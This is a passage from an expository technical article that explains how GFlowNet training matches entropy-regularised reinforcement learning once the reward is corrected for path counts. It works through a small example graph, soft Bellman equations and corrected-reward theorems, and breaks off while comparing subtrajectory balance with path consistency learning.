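# The equivalence between GFlowNet training and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, and what it means for safety claims

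## What are GFlowNets and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a machine learning model that builds objects one step at a time. Developers assign each finished object a positive number, called its reward, and train the model to produce objects with probability proportional to their reward, so a molecule with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, with drug discovery as the motivating case.

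Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning predates GFlowNets. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The entropy-regularised version adds a bonus for randomness, so the agent does best by choosing its actions somewhat randomly. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) showed that this problem and GFlowNet training coincide once the reward is corrected, although only the former looks like maximisation at first.

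### Sampling in proportion to reward

Drug discovery shows why someone might want a sampler instead of a search for the single best candidate. The reward there is usually a quick prediction of how a molecule will do in the laboratory, but it is sometimes wrong. If a chemist sends off a batch of near-copies of the top-scoring molecule and the prediction for that molecule is wrong, the whole batch fails. Bengio and colleagues wanted batches that cover many of the high-scoring regions, and they report that ordinary reward maximisation often settled on one or very few good molecules.

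Formally, there is a finite set of objects x, each with an object reward R(x) > 0. The target is the probability distribution

p(x) = R(x) / Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of R(x) over all objects. Computing R(x) for any one object is easy. Computing Z means visiting all of them, and an object that takes a hundred yes-or-no choices to describe comes in about 10³⁰ versions. So we know how much likelier one object should be than another, but we don't know the probability of either.

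The classical way around this is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a finished object, proposes small random changes and accepts or rejects each by comparing rewards. Z cancels out of the comparison. Deleu (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *Generative Flow Networks* that these chains converge slowly when large regions of low-reward objects separate the high-reward ones, and that successive samples tend to be similar. A GFlowNet moves the heavy computation into training, after which it builds each sample from scratch, independently of the previous one.

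### Building objects on a graph

Construction starts from an empty state, s0, and each step adds a piece until the object is finished. Drawing each state, whether a partial or finished object, as a point and each permitted step as an arrow gives a directed acyclic graph. It has no cycles because steps never remove pieces. The children of a state s are the states that one step can reach from s, and its parents are the states that lead to s in one step. A trajectory is a complete sequence of steps from s0 to a finished object.

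The graph breaks one enormous choice into many small ones. If s0 connected directly to every finished molecule, the first step would be as hard as the original problem.

Several trajectories can end in the same object. For example, a program can build the same molecule by attaching its fragments in different orders. If an object has ten pieces that can be added in any order, 10! (about 3.6 million) trajectories end in it. The path count n(x) is the number of trajectories that end in x. When n(x) is 1 for every x, the graph is a tree, as it is for text written strictly from left to right.

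Deleu uses the analogy of a Galton board, in which beads fall through rows of pins into bins. A bead can reach a middle bin by many routes but an outermost bin by only one. The observer cares about which bin the bead lands in, not the route it took. Similarly, a GFlowNet's target is a distribution over finished objects, but the model directly controls the sequence of steps.

The running example is a small graph. From s0, one can step to s1 or s2. From s1, one can finish at A or B, and from s2, at B or C.

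| Object | Reward R(x) | Target probability | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/8 | s0 → s1 → A |
| B | 4 | 1/2 | s0 → s1 → B and s0 → s2 → B |
| C | 3 | 3/8 | s0 → s2 → C |

Here Z = 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, which we can write down because there are only three objects. B is the only object with two trajectories.

### Flows and policies

The "flow" in the name comes from picturing the graph as a network of pipes. An amount Z of fluid enters at s0, divides at each junction and drains out at the finished objects. The aim is for exactly R(x) to drain out at each object x.

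Formally, a flow F assigns a non-negative number to every trajectory. The state flow F(s) is the sum of F over all trajectories that pass through s, and the edge flow F(s → s′) is the sum over all trajectories that use that step. Dividing either by the sum over all trajectories gives the probability that a trajectory sampled in proportion to F passes through that state or uses that step, so flows are unnormalised probabilities. The definitions also imply that flow is conserved. At every state s other than s0 and the finished objects, the incoming edge flows and the outgoing edge flows each sum to F(s).

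Nobody could store a number for each of several million trajectories. In practice GFlowNets use Markovian flows, in which the next step depends on the current state alone and the fluid has no memory of how it got there. The restriction costs nothing that matters here, because Deleu proves that every flow has a Markovian counterpart with the same edge flows. Two sets of probabilities then describe the whole flow:

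P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

P_B(s | s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s′)

The forward policy, P_F, gives the probability of each next construction step and generates the objects. The backward policy, P_B, gives a probability distribution over the parents that a given state could have come from. P_B determines how to divide the credit for an object among the routes that lead to it, and it isn't needed to generate objects.

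Bengio and colleagues prove by induction that following the flow gives the right distribution. They show that the forward policy visits state s with probability F(s)/F(s0). This holds at s0, where every trajectory begins. If it holds for all parents of s′, the probability of reaching s′ is the sum over those parents of F(s)/F(s0) × F(s → s′)/F(s). F(s) cancels and the incoming edge flows add up to F(s′), which leaves F(s′)/F(s0). If the flow at each finished object x is R(x), the model therefore builds x with probability R(x)/F(s0). These probabilities must sum to 1, so F(s0) equals Z. The proof also holds when several paths lead to the same object.

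In the running example, the flows into B must total 4, but the conditions don't determine how much comes through s1 and how much through s2. The split could be 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. Each split corresponds to a different backward policy at B and gives a different forward policy, but all of these forward policies build A, B and C with the same target probabilities. In general, the backward policy can be chosen freely, and together with the rewards it determines exactly one forward policy. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, note that practitioners commonly either fix the backward policy to be uniform over parents or train it along with everything else.

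### The balance conditions

A neural network that outputs arbitrary positive numbers will not generally output a valid flow, so training needs an equation that valid flows satisfy and that one can check on sampled data. The original paper used the flow matching condition, which says that the flow into each state equals the flow out of it. Checking this condition at a state requires summing over all of that state's parents and children.

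*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) added a condition that concerns a single step. Because both policies come from the same edge flow, one can write that edge flow in two ways, and the two must agree:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′),

with F(x) = R(x) whenever the step arrives at a finished object. This is the detailed balance condition, named after a similar equation for Markov chains. If it holds on every edge, the three ingredients define a valid flow with the right rewards at the end.

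Multiply the detailed balance equations along a whole trajectory and all the intermediate state flows cancel. What is left is the trajectory balance condition, from *Trajectory balance* (2022):

Z × (product of P_F over the steps) = R(x) × (product of P_B over the same steps).

If we divide both sides of the trajectory balance equation by Z, the left side becomes the probability of generating the trajectory forwards from s0. The right side becomes the probability of drawing x from the target distribution and then dismantling it piece by piece with the backward policy. Trajectory balance therefore means that these two procedures produce every trajectory with equal probability. The equation doesn't use state flows, but it does include Z, which is unknown, so the model has to learn an estimate of it.

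The training loss for each condition is the squared logarithm of the ratio of its two sides, which training pushes towards zero. Several of these losses are the same as reinforcement learning losses that have different names. The states, steps or trajectories in the training data needn't come from the model's current policy, as long as they cover the graph well enough.

The guarantee of exact sampling holds when the loss is exactly zero, which no large trained model achieves. Hu and colleagues bound the sampling error when the loss is small but not zero. They measure the error with the KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. They add the divergences in both directions between the model's distribution over finished objects and the target distribution. This sum is at most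 a constant times the square root of the average loss. The constant depends on how well the training data cover the places where the forward and backward flows disagree. If training never visits such a place, the bound gives no guarantee, however small the measured loss.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state follows each action, and a step reward r for each transition. Most treatments also include a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. When a model constructs objects on a graph, an action is the choice of the next state, its outcome is certain, every episode ends after finitely many steps, and discounting is unnecessary. A policy π(s′ | s) gives the probability of moving to each next state s′ from state s, so a GFlowNet's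 forward policy is a policy in this sense.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, and the ordinary objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a construction problem, one can set every step reward to zero until the object x is finished, then give a reward of log R(x). The logarithm is a convention for now, since it doesn't change which object is best, but it will matter once we add the entropy bonus.

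This objective rarely rewards randomness. A random policy's expected return is a weighted average of the returns of individual trajectories, so it can't exceed the return of the best one. Putting all the probability on the best trajectory therefore never lowers the expected return, and raises it unless the policy already chooses only among trajectories tied for the highest return. Tiapkin and colleagues accordingly describe the optimal policies as deterministic or close to it, so ordinary return maximisation can't be used to sample from a spread-out target distribution.

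On the example graph, a plain maximiser always builds B, for an average object reward of 4. It may choose randomly at s0, since both branches lead to B, but it never builds A or C. A sampler that hits the targets exactly averages 1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 4 + 3/8 × 3 = 3.25, so it does worse on the objective that the maximiser optimises.

### Adding the entropy bonus

Entropy measures how spread out a choice is. For a policy at state s it is H = −Σ π(s′ | s) log π(s′ | s), summed over the children s′. It is zero when the next step is certain, and with k options it reaches its maximum, log k, when all are equally likely. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, also called maximum-entropy or soft reinforcement learning, maximises the expected value of

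Σ [ r(s, s′) + α H(π(· | s)) ],

summed over the steps of the trajectory. The temperature α ≥ 0 sets the price of randomness relative to reward. At α = 0 the bonus vanishes and the ordinary objective returns.

The bonus counts at every step, so an agent at s has to weigh the randomness still available further down the graph as well as the rewards. The soft value V(s) captures both: it is the best achievable return plus entropy bonus from s onwards. Write Q(s, s′) for the same quantity given that the next step goes to s′. The optimal values satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

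Q(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, s′) / α )

π(s′ | s) = exp( (Q(s, s′) − V(s)) / α )

The sum again runs over the children of s. The first line defines the Q-value of a step as its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The second replaces the maximum over options in the ordinary Bellman equation with a "log-sum-exp". The third uses a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities, exponentially favouring higher values. On an acyclic graph, a single backward pass from the finished objects to s0 solves the whole system.

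The log-sum-exp and the softmax both come from solving the one-step problem. At state s, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises Σ π(s′ | s) Q(s, s′) + αH. This expression equals V(s) − α × KL(π, softmax), with V(s) as defined in the second line. Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is never negative, so the best policy is the softmax, which makes the divergence zero and attains the value V(s). For any positive α, the optimal policy therefore gives every available step some probability. The optimal policy is itself random here, whereas much of reinforcement learning adds random actions during training so that the agent explores, then removes them at the end.

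A single choice between two finished objects with rewards 4 and 1 shows what α does. With log R(x) as the return, the softmax picks each object with probability proportional to R(x) raised to the power 1/α. It picks the better object 67% of the time at α = 2, 80% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 1/2. At α = 0.1, it picks the worse object only about once in a million draws. Tiapkin and colleagues note that as α goes to zero, the log-sum-exp becomes the ordinary maximum and the softmax becomes a uniform choice among the options tied for best.

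GFlowNet users raise R(x) to an adjustable power β, the reward exponent, before training so that sampling favours high rewards more strongly. In the two-object case, β has exactly the same effect as 1/α.

At α = 1, the softmax in that case gives probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5, which equal R(x)/Z because the exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats GFlowNets as the special case of soft reinforcement learning with α = 1 and no discounting. On graphs where several trajectories reach the same object, the agreement holds only if one also corrects the step rewards.

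Bengio and colleagues presented GFlowNets in 2021 as an alternative to maximising reward, and later arguments for their safety depend on that difference. If training a GFlowNet is a way of maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, those arguments need to be re-examined.

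## Why does plain entropy-regularised RL miss the target, and how does a corrected reward fix it?

Plain soft RL is the simplest way to apply entropy-regularised reinforcement learning to a sampling problem. It sets α = 1, gives the agent a reward of log R(x) when it finishes object x, and gives no reward before that. On a tree, its optimal policy builds each object with probability R(x)/Z. Bengio and colleagues showed that on most other graphs the probability is proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of trajectories that build x, so objects with many trajectories are sampled too often. They introduced GFlowNets partly to avoid this bias. Two years later, Tiapkin and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can also avoid it with a different choice of step rewards.

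### How extra paths distort the distribution

The soft Bellman equations give the log-probability of each step under the optimal policy:

log π(s′ | s) = ( r(s, s′) + V(s′) − V(s) ) / α.

Now add these up along a trajectory τ. Every intermediate value enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the last reward is zero, so only V(s0) survives:

π(τ) = exp( (return of τ − V(s0)) / α ).

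*Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning* (Mohammadpour, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) credits this formula to a 2013 transport-research paper on route choice in networks. V(s0) is the same for every trajectory, so the relative probability of two trajectories depends only on their returns. At α = 1, with log R(x) as the only reward, each trajectory that ends in x has a probability proportional to R(x). The probability of building x is the sum over all n(x) of these trajectories, so it is proportional to n(x)R(x).

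In the running example, one trajectory leads to A with weight 1, two lead to B with weight 4 each, and one leads to C with weight 3, for a total weight of 12. Plain soft RL therefore builds A, B and C with probabilities 1/12, 2/3 and 1/4, whereas the targets were 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the bias on a graph of the same shape, where the middle object is a small molecule whose fragments can be added in either order.

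In their original proof, Bengio and colleagues instead unfold the graph into a tree by treating each partial trajectory as a separate state, so B becomes two leaves, each with reward 4. Sampling on the tree is correct for each leaf, but B collects the probability of both. *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (2023) points out that one can convert any such graph into a tree by attaching to each state the history that led to it. To remove the bias, one must also divide R(x) among the copies of x.

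The soft values show the double counting. With the plain reward, exp V(s1) = 1 + 4 = 5 and exp V(s2) = 4 + 3 = 7, so exp V(s0) = 12, although the rewards of the three objects add up to 8. The reward of B counts in full at both s1 and s2. The flow at an intermediate state is also a sum of the rewards reachable from it, but each reward is weighted, and *GFlowNet Foundations* explains that the weights prevent double counting.

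The entropy bonus rewards any randomness in the trajectory, including randomness in the order of construction that makes no difference to the object. An agent that always builds B can still choose between s1 and s2 with equal probability and gain an entropy bonus of log 2. For an object x with n(x) trajectories, the agent can gain up to log n(x) this way, so building x is worth log R(x) + log n(x) to it, or log(n(x)R(x)).

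Suppose two objects have the same reward, but one has five pieces and the other has ten, and the pieces can be added in any order. The smaller object has 120 trajectories and the larger has 3,628,800, so plain soft RL builds the larger one about 30,000 times as often. Bengio and colleagues warn that for molecules this bias grows exponentially with trajectory length, which favours large molecules regardless of their quality.

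The effect is even worse on the hypergrid, a standard test problem for GFlowNets. The agent starts in one corner of a grid, increases one coordinate by one at each step, and may stop anywhere. Mohammadpour and colleagues note that on a 64 × 64 grid the path count of the opposite corner is 126!/(63!)², too large for a 64-bit integer. That is about 6 × 10³⁶, while the two neighbouring corners each have a path count of 1. All four corners have the same reward, but in practice plain soft RL would never stop at those two.

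### Graphs on which the bias does no harm

If every object has the same path count, the factor n(x) is a constant and disappears when we normalise the probabilities. On trees the constant is 1. Deleu shows that on a tree with a terminal reward the agreement goes deeper than the final distribution, because the flow matching condition is the soft Bellman equations after taking logarithms. A state s′ on a tree has a single parent s, so the whole flow into s′ comes along one edge, and the condition reads

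F(s → s′) = Σ F(s′ → s″),

summed over the children of s′. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a log-sum-exp over the logarithms of the outgoing flows, which is how soft values combine.

The number of trajectories to each object can also be a constant larger than 1. Deleu and colleagues give the example of assigning values to n variables in any order. Every complete assignment has exactly n! trajectories, so the plain reward gives the right distribution. They still treat this as a special case and recommend correcting the reward in general.

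Objects of equal size can still have different numbers of trajectories. One of their test problems builds evolutionary trees by merging smaller trees in pairs, and every finished tree over the same species takes the same number of merges. With four species, a tree that joins two pairs has two trajectories, since either pair can merge first, while a tree that adds the species one after another has only one. Plain soft RL would therefore favour the balanced tree by a factor of two.

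In some applications, the goal is to sample trajectories themselves. *SkillFlow* (2026), which applies GFlowNet training to orchestrating AI agents, defines rewards on trajectories and states that sampling them in proportion to R(τ)^β is optimal for the entropy-regularised objective with reward log R(τ) and temperature 1/β. No two trajectories share an outcome in this setting, so the reward doesn't need to be corrected for the number of paths.

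Tiapkin and colleagues report that *GFlowNet Foundations* concluded from the n(x)R(x) result that the two frameworks are equivalent only on trees. For the plain reward, that is correct except when n(x) is the same for every x. But the plain reward is zero until the last step, and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning also allows rewards at earlier steps.

### A reward that cancels the path count

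Theorem 1 of Tiapkin and colleagues starts from a GFlowNet with object reward R and a fixed backward policy P_B. On the same graph, it defines a reinforcement learning problem with α = 1, no discounting, and these rewards:

- log P_B(s | s′) for each construction step from s to s′
- log R(x) for finishing at object x

The optimal policy of this problem is exactly the forward policy that P_B and R determine. The soft values are the logarithms of the flows, with V(s) = log F(s) for every state and Q(s, s′) = log F(s → s′) for every construction step.

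Formally, the agent collects log R(x) when it makes one extra move from x to an absorbing end state. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues describe the absorbing state as a standard technical device that leaves the return unchanged.

The corrections are logarithms of probabilities, so they are never positive. They penalise entering a state that has several parents. Under a uniform backward policy, entering a state with k parents reduces the reward by log k. In a tree, no state has more than one parent, so every correction is zero, which recovers the 2021 result.

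The trajectory formula from earlier shows why the charges are the right size. At α = 1, a trajectory to x now has weight

R(x) × (product of P_B over its steps).

*GFlowNet Foundations* proves a lemma that these products sum to 1 over all trajectories from s0 to a given state. A walk that starts at x and repeatedly samples a parent from P_B must end at s0, because the graph is finite and has no cycles, and s0 is the only state without parents. Each trajectory from s0 to x is a possible outcome of this walk in reverse, and its product is the probability of that outcome. The total weight of x is therefore R(x), however many trajectories lead to it.

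The penalties in the corrected reward cancel the entropy bonus for varying the order. When the agent splits its visits to x among the trajectories exactly as P_B does, the average penalty equals the entropy bonus from that split.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove the full theorem by backward induction, working from the finished objects towards s0. At a finished object x, the only thing left to collect is log R(x), so V(x) = log R(x) = log F(x). Now take any other state s and suppose that V(s′) = log F(s′) for all its children. The soft Bellman equation for a step gives

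Q(s, s′) = log P_B(s | s′) + log F(s′).

By definition P_B(s | s′) = F(s → s′)/F(s′), so F(s′) cancels and Q(s, s′) = log F(s → s′). The value of s is the log-sum-exp of these quantities:

V(s) = log Σ F(s → s′) = log F(s),

where the last equality holds because flow is conserved. The optimal policy is exp(Q(s, s′) − V(s)) = F(s → s′)/F(s), which is the definition of the forward policy. Since the graph has no cycles, one can always order the states so that the children come before their parents in this argument, and the induction reaches every state.

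In the running example, B is the only state with two parents. With a uniform backward policy, the correction therefore subtracts log 2 from the reward on each step into B and nothing on other steps, so each trajectory to B has a return of log 4 − log 2 = log 2.

| State | exp V with the plain reward | exp V with the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| s2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
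| s0 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The last column lists the flows, and the flow at s0 is Z. The agent goes to s1 with probability 3/8 and to s2 with probability 5/8. It builds B from s1 with probability 2/3 and from s2 with probability 2/5, so the total probability of B is 3/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The probability of A is 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 and that of C is 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8, as required.

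In the other split of B's flow, 3 units pass through s1 and 1 through s2, so P_B attributes B to s1 with probability 3/4. The correction then subtracts log(4/3) from the reward for stepping into B from s1, and log 4 from the reward for stepping into B from s2. The flows at s1 and s2 are both 4, so the agent first moves to each with probability 1/2, and it still matches the target probabilities.

The theorem does require the backward policy to stay fixed, since training it would change the rewards while the agent learns from them.

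GFlowNet losses compare logarithms of flows. Earlier papers justified this only on numerical grounds, because flows near s0 are exponentially larger than flows near the finished objects and it would be hard for a network to output both. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the logarithm also has a meaning under the theorem, since log flows are soft values, which soft reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate.

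### From a policy's value to its sampling error

The theorem describes the optimal policy, but training produces an imperfect one. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore derive an exact expression for the value of any policy π in the corrected problem.

The entropy of π at a state is the expected value of −log π(s′ | s), so the value of π, counting both rewards and entropy, is

V^π(s0) = E[ log R(x) + Σ log P_B(s | s′) − Σ log π(s′ | s) ],

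where the expectation is over trajectories that π generates and the sums run over the steps. Write q(τ) for the probability that π generates the trajectory τ, which is the product of its step probabilities. Write p(τ) for the distribution

p(τ) = R(x)/Z × (product of P_B over the steps),

which trajectory balance requires the policy to match. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) uses the same distribution as the target in its analysis of a GFlowNet loss. The first two terms in the expectation add up to log(Z × p(τ)) and the third is −log q(τ), so

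V^π(s0) = log Z − KL(q, p).

Raising the value therefore brings the policy's trajectory distribution closer to the backward-defined one. The value is at most log Z, and a policy reaches log Z only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the policy samples from the target distribution.

What matters to the user is the error over objects. Let d(x) be the probability that π builds x. Merging all the trajectories that end in the same object can only hide differences between two distributions, so

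log Z − V^π(s0) = KL(q, p) ≥ KL(d, R/Z).

A policy that is nearly optimal in the reinforcement learning sense is therefore also a nearly correct sampler. Pinsker's inequality uses the KL divergence to bound the error in the policy's probabilities. If its value is within 0.02 of log Z (in natural logarithms), the probability the policy gives to any set of objects is within 0.1 of the correct probability.

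This is hard to use as a test because log Z is usually unknown. The value of a trained policy estimates a lower bound on log Z, but we can't tell from the value alone how far below log Z it lies.

The bound also holds in only one direction. The gap between the two divergences is the average mismatch in how the policy and P_B split each object among its trajectories. This mismatch lowers the value, even though no user would care about it. In the running example, the best possible value under the uniform backward policy is log 8 ≈ 2.079. The policy that begins with a fair coin flip samples the objects perfectly, but its value is only 2.014 because it reaches B through s1 three times as often as through s2. The biased policy of plain soft RL, which builds B two-thirds of the time, has a higher value of 2.023 under the same corrected rewards. This can't happen at the optimum, but the value isn't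 a safe way to rank policies that fall short of it.

Tiapkin and colleagues discuss minimising the error over objects directly, which falls under a generalisation of reinforcement learning called convex Markov decision processes. The drawback, already noted in *GFlowNet Foundations*, is that the algorithms need a good estimate of d(x), which changes whenever the policy does. Computing d(x) exactly means summing over every trajectory that ends in x. In the trajectory version, every quantity except Z comes from the single trajectory the agent has just generated, and log Z is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

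### Scaling the correction with the temperature

The theorem sets α = 1, and changing the temperature without changing the corrections reintroduces a bias. Tiapkin and colleagues explain that solving the problem at temperature α with rewards r gives the same policy as solving it at temperature 1 with rewards r/α. Dividing log R(x) by α raises R(x) to the power 1/α, which is the intended effect when someone wants a more selective sampler. But the division also raises the backward probabilities to the same power, so they no longer sum to 1 over the trajectories that lead to an object.

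In the running example with α = 1/2 and the uniform backward policy, the intended target is proportional to the squared rewards 1, 16 and 9, so B should appear with probability 16/26, or about 62%. With unscaled corrections, each of the two trajectories to B has weight (4 × 1/2)² = 4, giving B a total weight of 8, while A has weight 1 and C has weight 9. B therefore appears with probability 8/18, or about 44%.

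This is lower than B's probability at α = 1, even though B has the highest reward and lowering the temperature should have favoured it. C is now the most common object, with probability 1/2. As α approaches zero, the probability of building C approaches 1, because a trajectory to C has a return of log 3 and each trajectory to B has a return of only log 2.

When the backward policy gives equal probability to all trajectories into an object, the agent samples objects in proportion to R(x)^(1/α) times n(x)^(1 − 1/α). The second factor makes objects with many trajectories less likely when α is below 1 and more likely when α is above 1. At very high temperatures the corrections have little effect, and this factor approaches n(x), the original path-count bias.

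Multiplying the corrections by α as well fixes this. Each construction step then has reward α log P_B(s | s′), the trajectories in the example have weights 1, 8, 8 and 9, and B gets its target probability of 16/26. Alternatively, one can keep α = 1 and use the reward exponent β instead. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning baselines in the 2021 GFlowNet paper used other temperatures and no intermediate corrections, so they were training towards a biased distribution.

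### Correcting whole trajectories

Deleu and colleagues generalise the theorem by noticing that the individual step rewards don't matter for the final distribution. By the trajectory formula, only the return does. They therefore require only that the rewards along each trajectory to x add up to

log R(x) + α × (sum of log P_B over the steps).

Dividing the total corrected reward of a trajectory ending at x by the temperature α and exponentiating gives that trajectory a weight of R(x)^(1/α) times its backward probability. The backward probabilities of all the trajectories ending at x add up to 1, so x has total weight R(x)^(1/α) at any temperature.

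This leaves the designer free to decide when the agent receives its rewards. Learning the structure of a Bayesian network is a good example. A Bayesian network is a graph of direct dependencies between variables, and an agent can build one by adding an arrow at a time to an empty graph. Every intermediate graph is a valid candidate with a score of its own, and the agent can stop at any of them. Deleu and colleagues pay the improvement at each step,

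r(s, s′) = log R(s′) − log R(s) + α log P_B(s | s′),

and nothing for stopping. Along a trajectory the improvements telescope to log R(x), apart from a constant for the empty graph. The optimal policy is the same as before, but now the agent gets feedback on every arrow as it adds it. Tiapkin and colleagues' version, with log R(x) paid only at the end, doesn't cover this case.

Spreading out the rewards changes the soft values, so they no longer equal the log flows. In the Bayesian network example at α = 1, the soft value of a state becomes log F(s) − log R(s), because the agent has already received credit for the graph built so far.

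The trajectory version also allows backward policies with memory, where the choice of which piece to remove depends on the pieces already removed. The proof requires only a probability distribution over the trajectories that end at each object.

The argument also runs in reverse, which shows that these are the only rewards that work. Suppose some reward function makes the agent sample in proportion to R(x)^(1/α). The total weight of the trajectories into x must be a constant times R(x)^(1/α). Dividing each trajectory's weight by that total gives a probability distribution over the trajectories into x, which is a backward policy, possibly one with memory. Up to a constant, the returns are exactly those in the formula of Deleu and colleagues. Any correction that removes the path-count bias is therefore a choice of how to split each object's weight among its trajectories, even if its designer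 never mentions a backward policy.

### Correcting by the path count

Mohammadpour and colleagues arrive at a correction of this kind without starting from GFlowNets. If plain soft RL samples in proportion to n(x)R(x), the obvious remedy is to divide the reward by n(x). At α = 1 they pay

log R(x) − log n(x)

for finishing x, and nothing before that. In the running example the reward for B falls from log 4 to log 2, and the optimal policy is the same as with the uniform backward policy.

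This requires knowing the path count n(x), which can be computed recursively, since n(s0) = 1 and every other state's count is the sum of its parents' counts. On a small graph one can tabulate every count, but the table grows exponentially with trajectory length, so Mohammadpour and colleagues propose learning log n instead.

They do this with a second reinforcement learning problem on the same graph, with all the arrows reversed. The agent starts at a finished object, removes pieces until it reaches s0, and receives no reward at any point. Taking the logarithm of the recursion gives

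log n(s′) = log Σ exp(log n(s)),

summed over the parents of s′. This is the soft Bellman equation for the reversed problem, so log n(s′) is the soft value of s′ there. All of that value comes from the entropy bonus. In other words, log n(x) is the largest amount of randomness that one can put into the order of dismantling x.

The optimal policy of the reversed problem moves from s′ to the parent s with probability n(s)/n(s′), and Mohammadpour and colleagues prove that this is the backward policy for their corrected reward. Along a trajectory, the ratios telescope to n(s0)/n(x) = 1/n(x). Every trajectory into x is therefore equally likely under this backward policy, and the logarithms of its step probabilities add up to −log n(x). Each trajectory has the same return whether this sum is added to the reward step by step, as in Theorem 1, or all at once at the end, so the optimal policy is also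 the same.

Choosing uniformly among the trajectories that build each object is also the most random way to sample the target. The entropy of a policy's trajectories is the entropy of the finished objects plus the average entropy of the order in which the policy builds each one. The target fixes the entropy of the objects for any exact sampler. The entropy of the build order for an object x is at most log n(x), where n(x) is the number of trajectories that build x, and a uniform choice reaches that maximum. Mohammadpour and colleagues call a GFlowNet with this uniform backward policy a maximum entropy GFlowNet and prove that it is unique.

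A backward policy that is uniform over parents needn't be uniform over trajectories. The paper's example has a single object T and two intermediate states, which I'll label u and v. The trajectories are s0 → u → T, s0 → v → u → T and s0 → v → T. Choosing uniformly between the parents of T gives u and v a probability of 1/2 each. Because u also has two parents, its half is split again, and the trajectories have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. To make them equally likely, the backward policy must choose u with probability 2/3, since two of the three trajectories pass through it. This raises the entropy of the trajectory distribution from 1.04 to log 3, or 1.10.

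On the 64 × 64 hypergrid, a uniform choice of parents concentrates the flow along the two edges that meet at the starting corner, because a random walk back towards the start tends to hit one of those edges early and then has to follow it. The maximum entropy version spreads the flow more evenly over the interior.

A poor estimate of n does more damage in the final reward than in a backward policy. Suppose someone estimates n(B) as 3 in the running example. Subtracting log 3 from the final reward leaves each trajectory to B with weight 4/3, so B appears with probability 2/5 instead of 1/2. If the estimates are used in a backward policy instead, and make s1 look three times as well connected as s2, that policy attributes B to s1 with probability 3/4. The matching forward policy still samples every object correctly and only loses some entropy. Mohammadpour and colleagues also note that a GFlowNet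 trained with estimated counts remains valid as long as the estimates are positive, while the version with the corrected final reward has no such guarantee.

In Mohammadpour and colleagues' experiments, learning the counts was easier than learning the policy. One task builds molecules from fragments and is structured enough to calculate n exactly, and the learned values came close to the exact ones. All the methods found equally good top molecules on that task, so the choice of backward policy made little difference. It mattered more on a harder task that builds molecules as general graphs, where calculating the exact counts required too much computation. The maximum entropy GFlowNet found about 71,300 high-reward modes, compared with 63,900 for the method that subtracts log n from the final reward, 60,500 for a learned backward policy and 52,900 for a uniform one. On the 64 × 64 hypergrid,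 the method with the corrected final reward missed some high-reward regions entirely, which the researchers expected more exploration to fix.

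## Which GFlowNet training losses are reinforcement learning algorithms under another name?

Most of the widely used GFlowNet losses match existing reinforcement learning algorithms, some more closely than others. The corrected reward in Theorem 1 of Tiapkin and colleagues turns GFlowNet training into a reinforcement learning problem, but that alone doesn't establish the match, because many algorithms can solve the same problem. These algorithms differ in what the network outputs, which data they can learn from and how noisy their updates are.

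### Three strengths of equivalence

The weakest claim is that two methods have the same optimal policy. Perfect training with either one produces the same policy, but they can reach it in completely different ways. Theorem 1 is a claim of this kind, and it covers any algorithm that solves the corrected problem. Deleu and colleagues point out that soft actor-critic, a popular soft reinforcement learning algorithm, has no natural counterpart among the GFlowNet losses. With the corrected reward, it still has the same optimal policy as those losses.

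Tiapkin and colleagues train GFlowNets with Munchausen DQN, which adds a fraction m of α log π(s′ | s) to the target for each Q-value. This lowers the effective temperature from α to (1 − m)α, so they match the optimum by setting α to 1/(1 − m), which brings the effective temperature back to 1.

The claim that two methods have the same loss function is much stronger. It means that, for any network parameters and training data, the two losses are equal up to a constant factor, and so are their gradients. Two programs that start from the same parameters and see the same data will therefore produce the same sequence of models, provided their learning rates are adjusted for that factor.

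Two methods that compute different quantities can also have the same expected gradient, which means that their average updates point in the same direction. For GFlowNets, this holds when training is on-policy, so that the current policy generates all the trajectories it learns from.

### Subtrajectory balance is path consistency learning

Detailed balance checks one step and trajectory balance checks a whole trajectory. Subtrajectory balance, from 2023, checks any stretch of a trajectory, from a state u to a later state w. Its loss is the square of this residual:

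log F(w) − log F(u) + Σ [ log P_B(s | s′) − log P_F(s′ | s) ],

where the sum runs over the steps s → s′ between u and w.

Path consistency learning is a soft reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. It trains a policy π and a soft value function V together, and its loss is the square of this residual:

V(w) − V(u) + Σ [ r(s, s′) − α log π(s′ | s) ].

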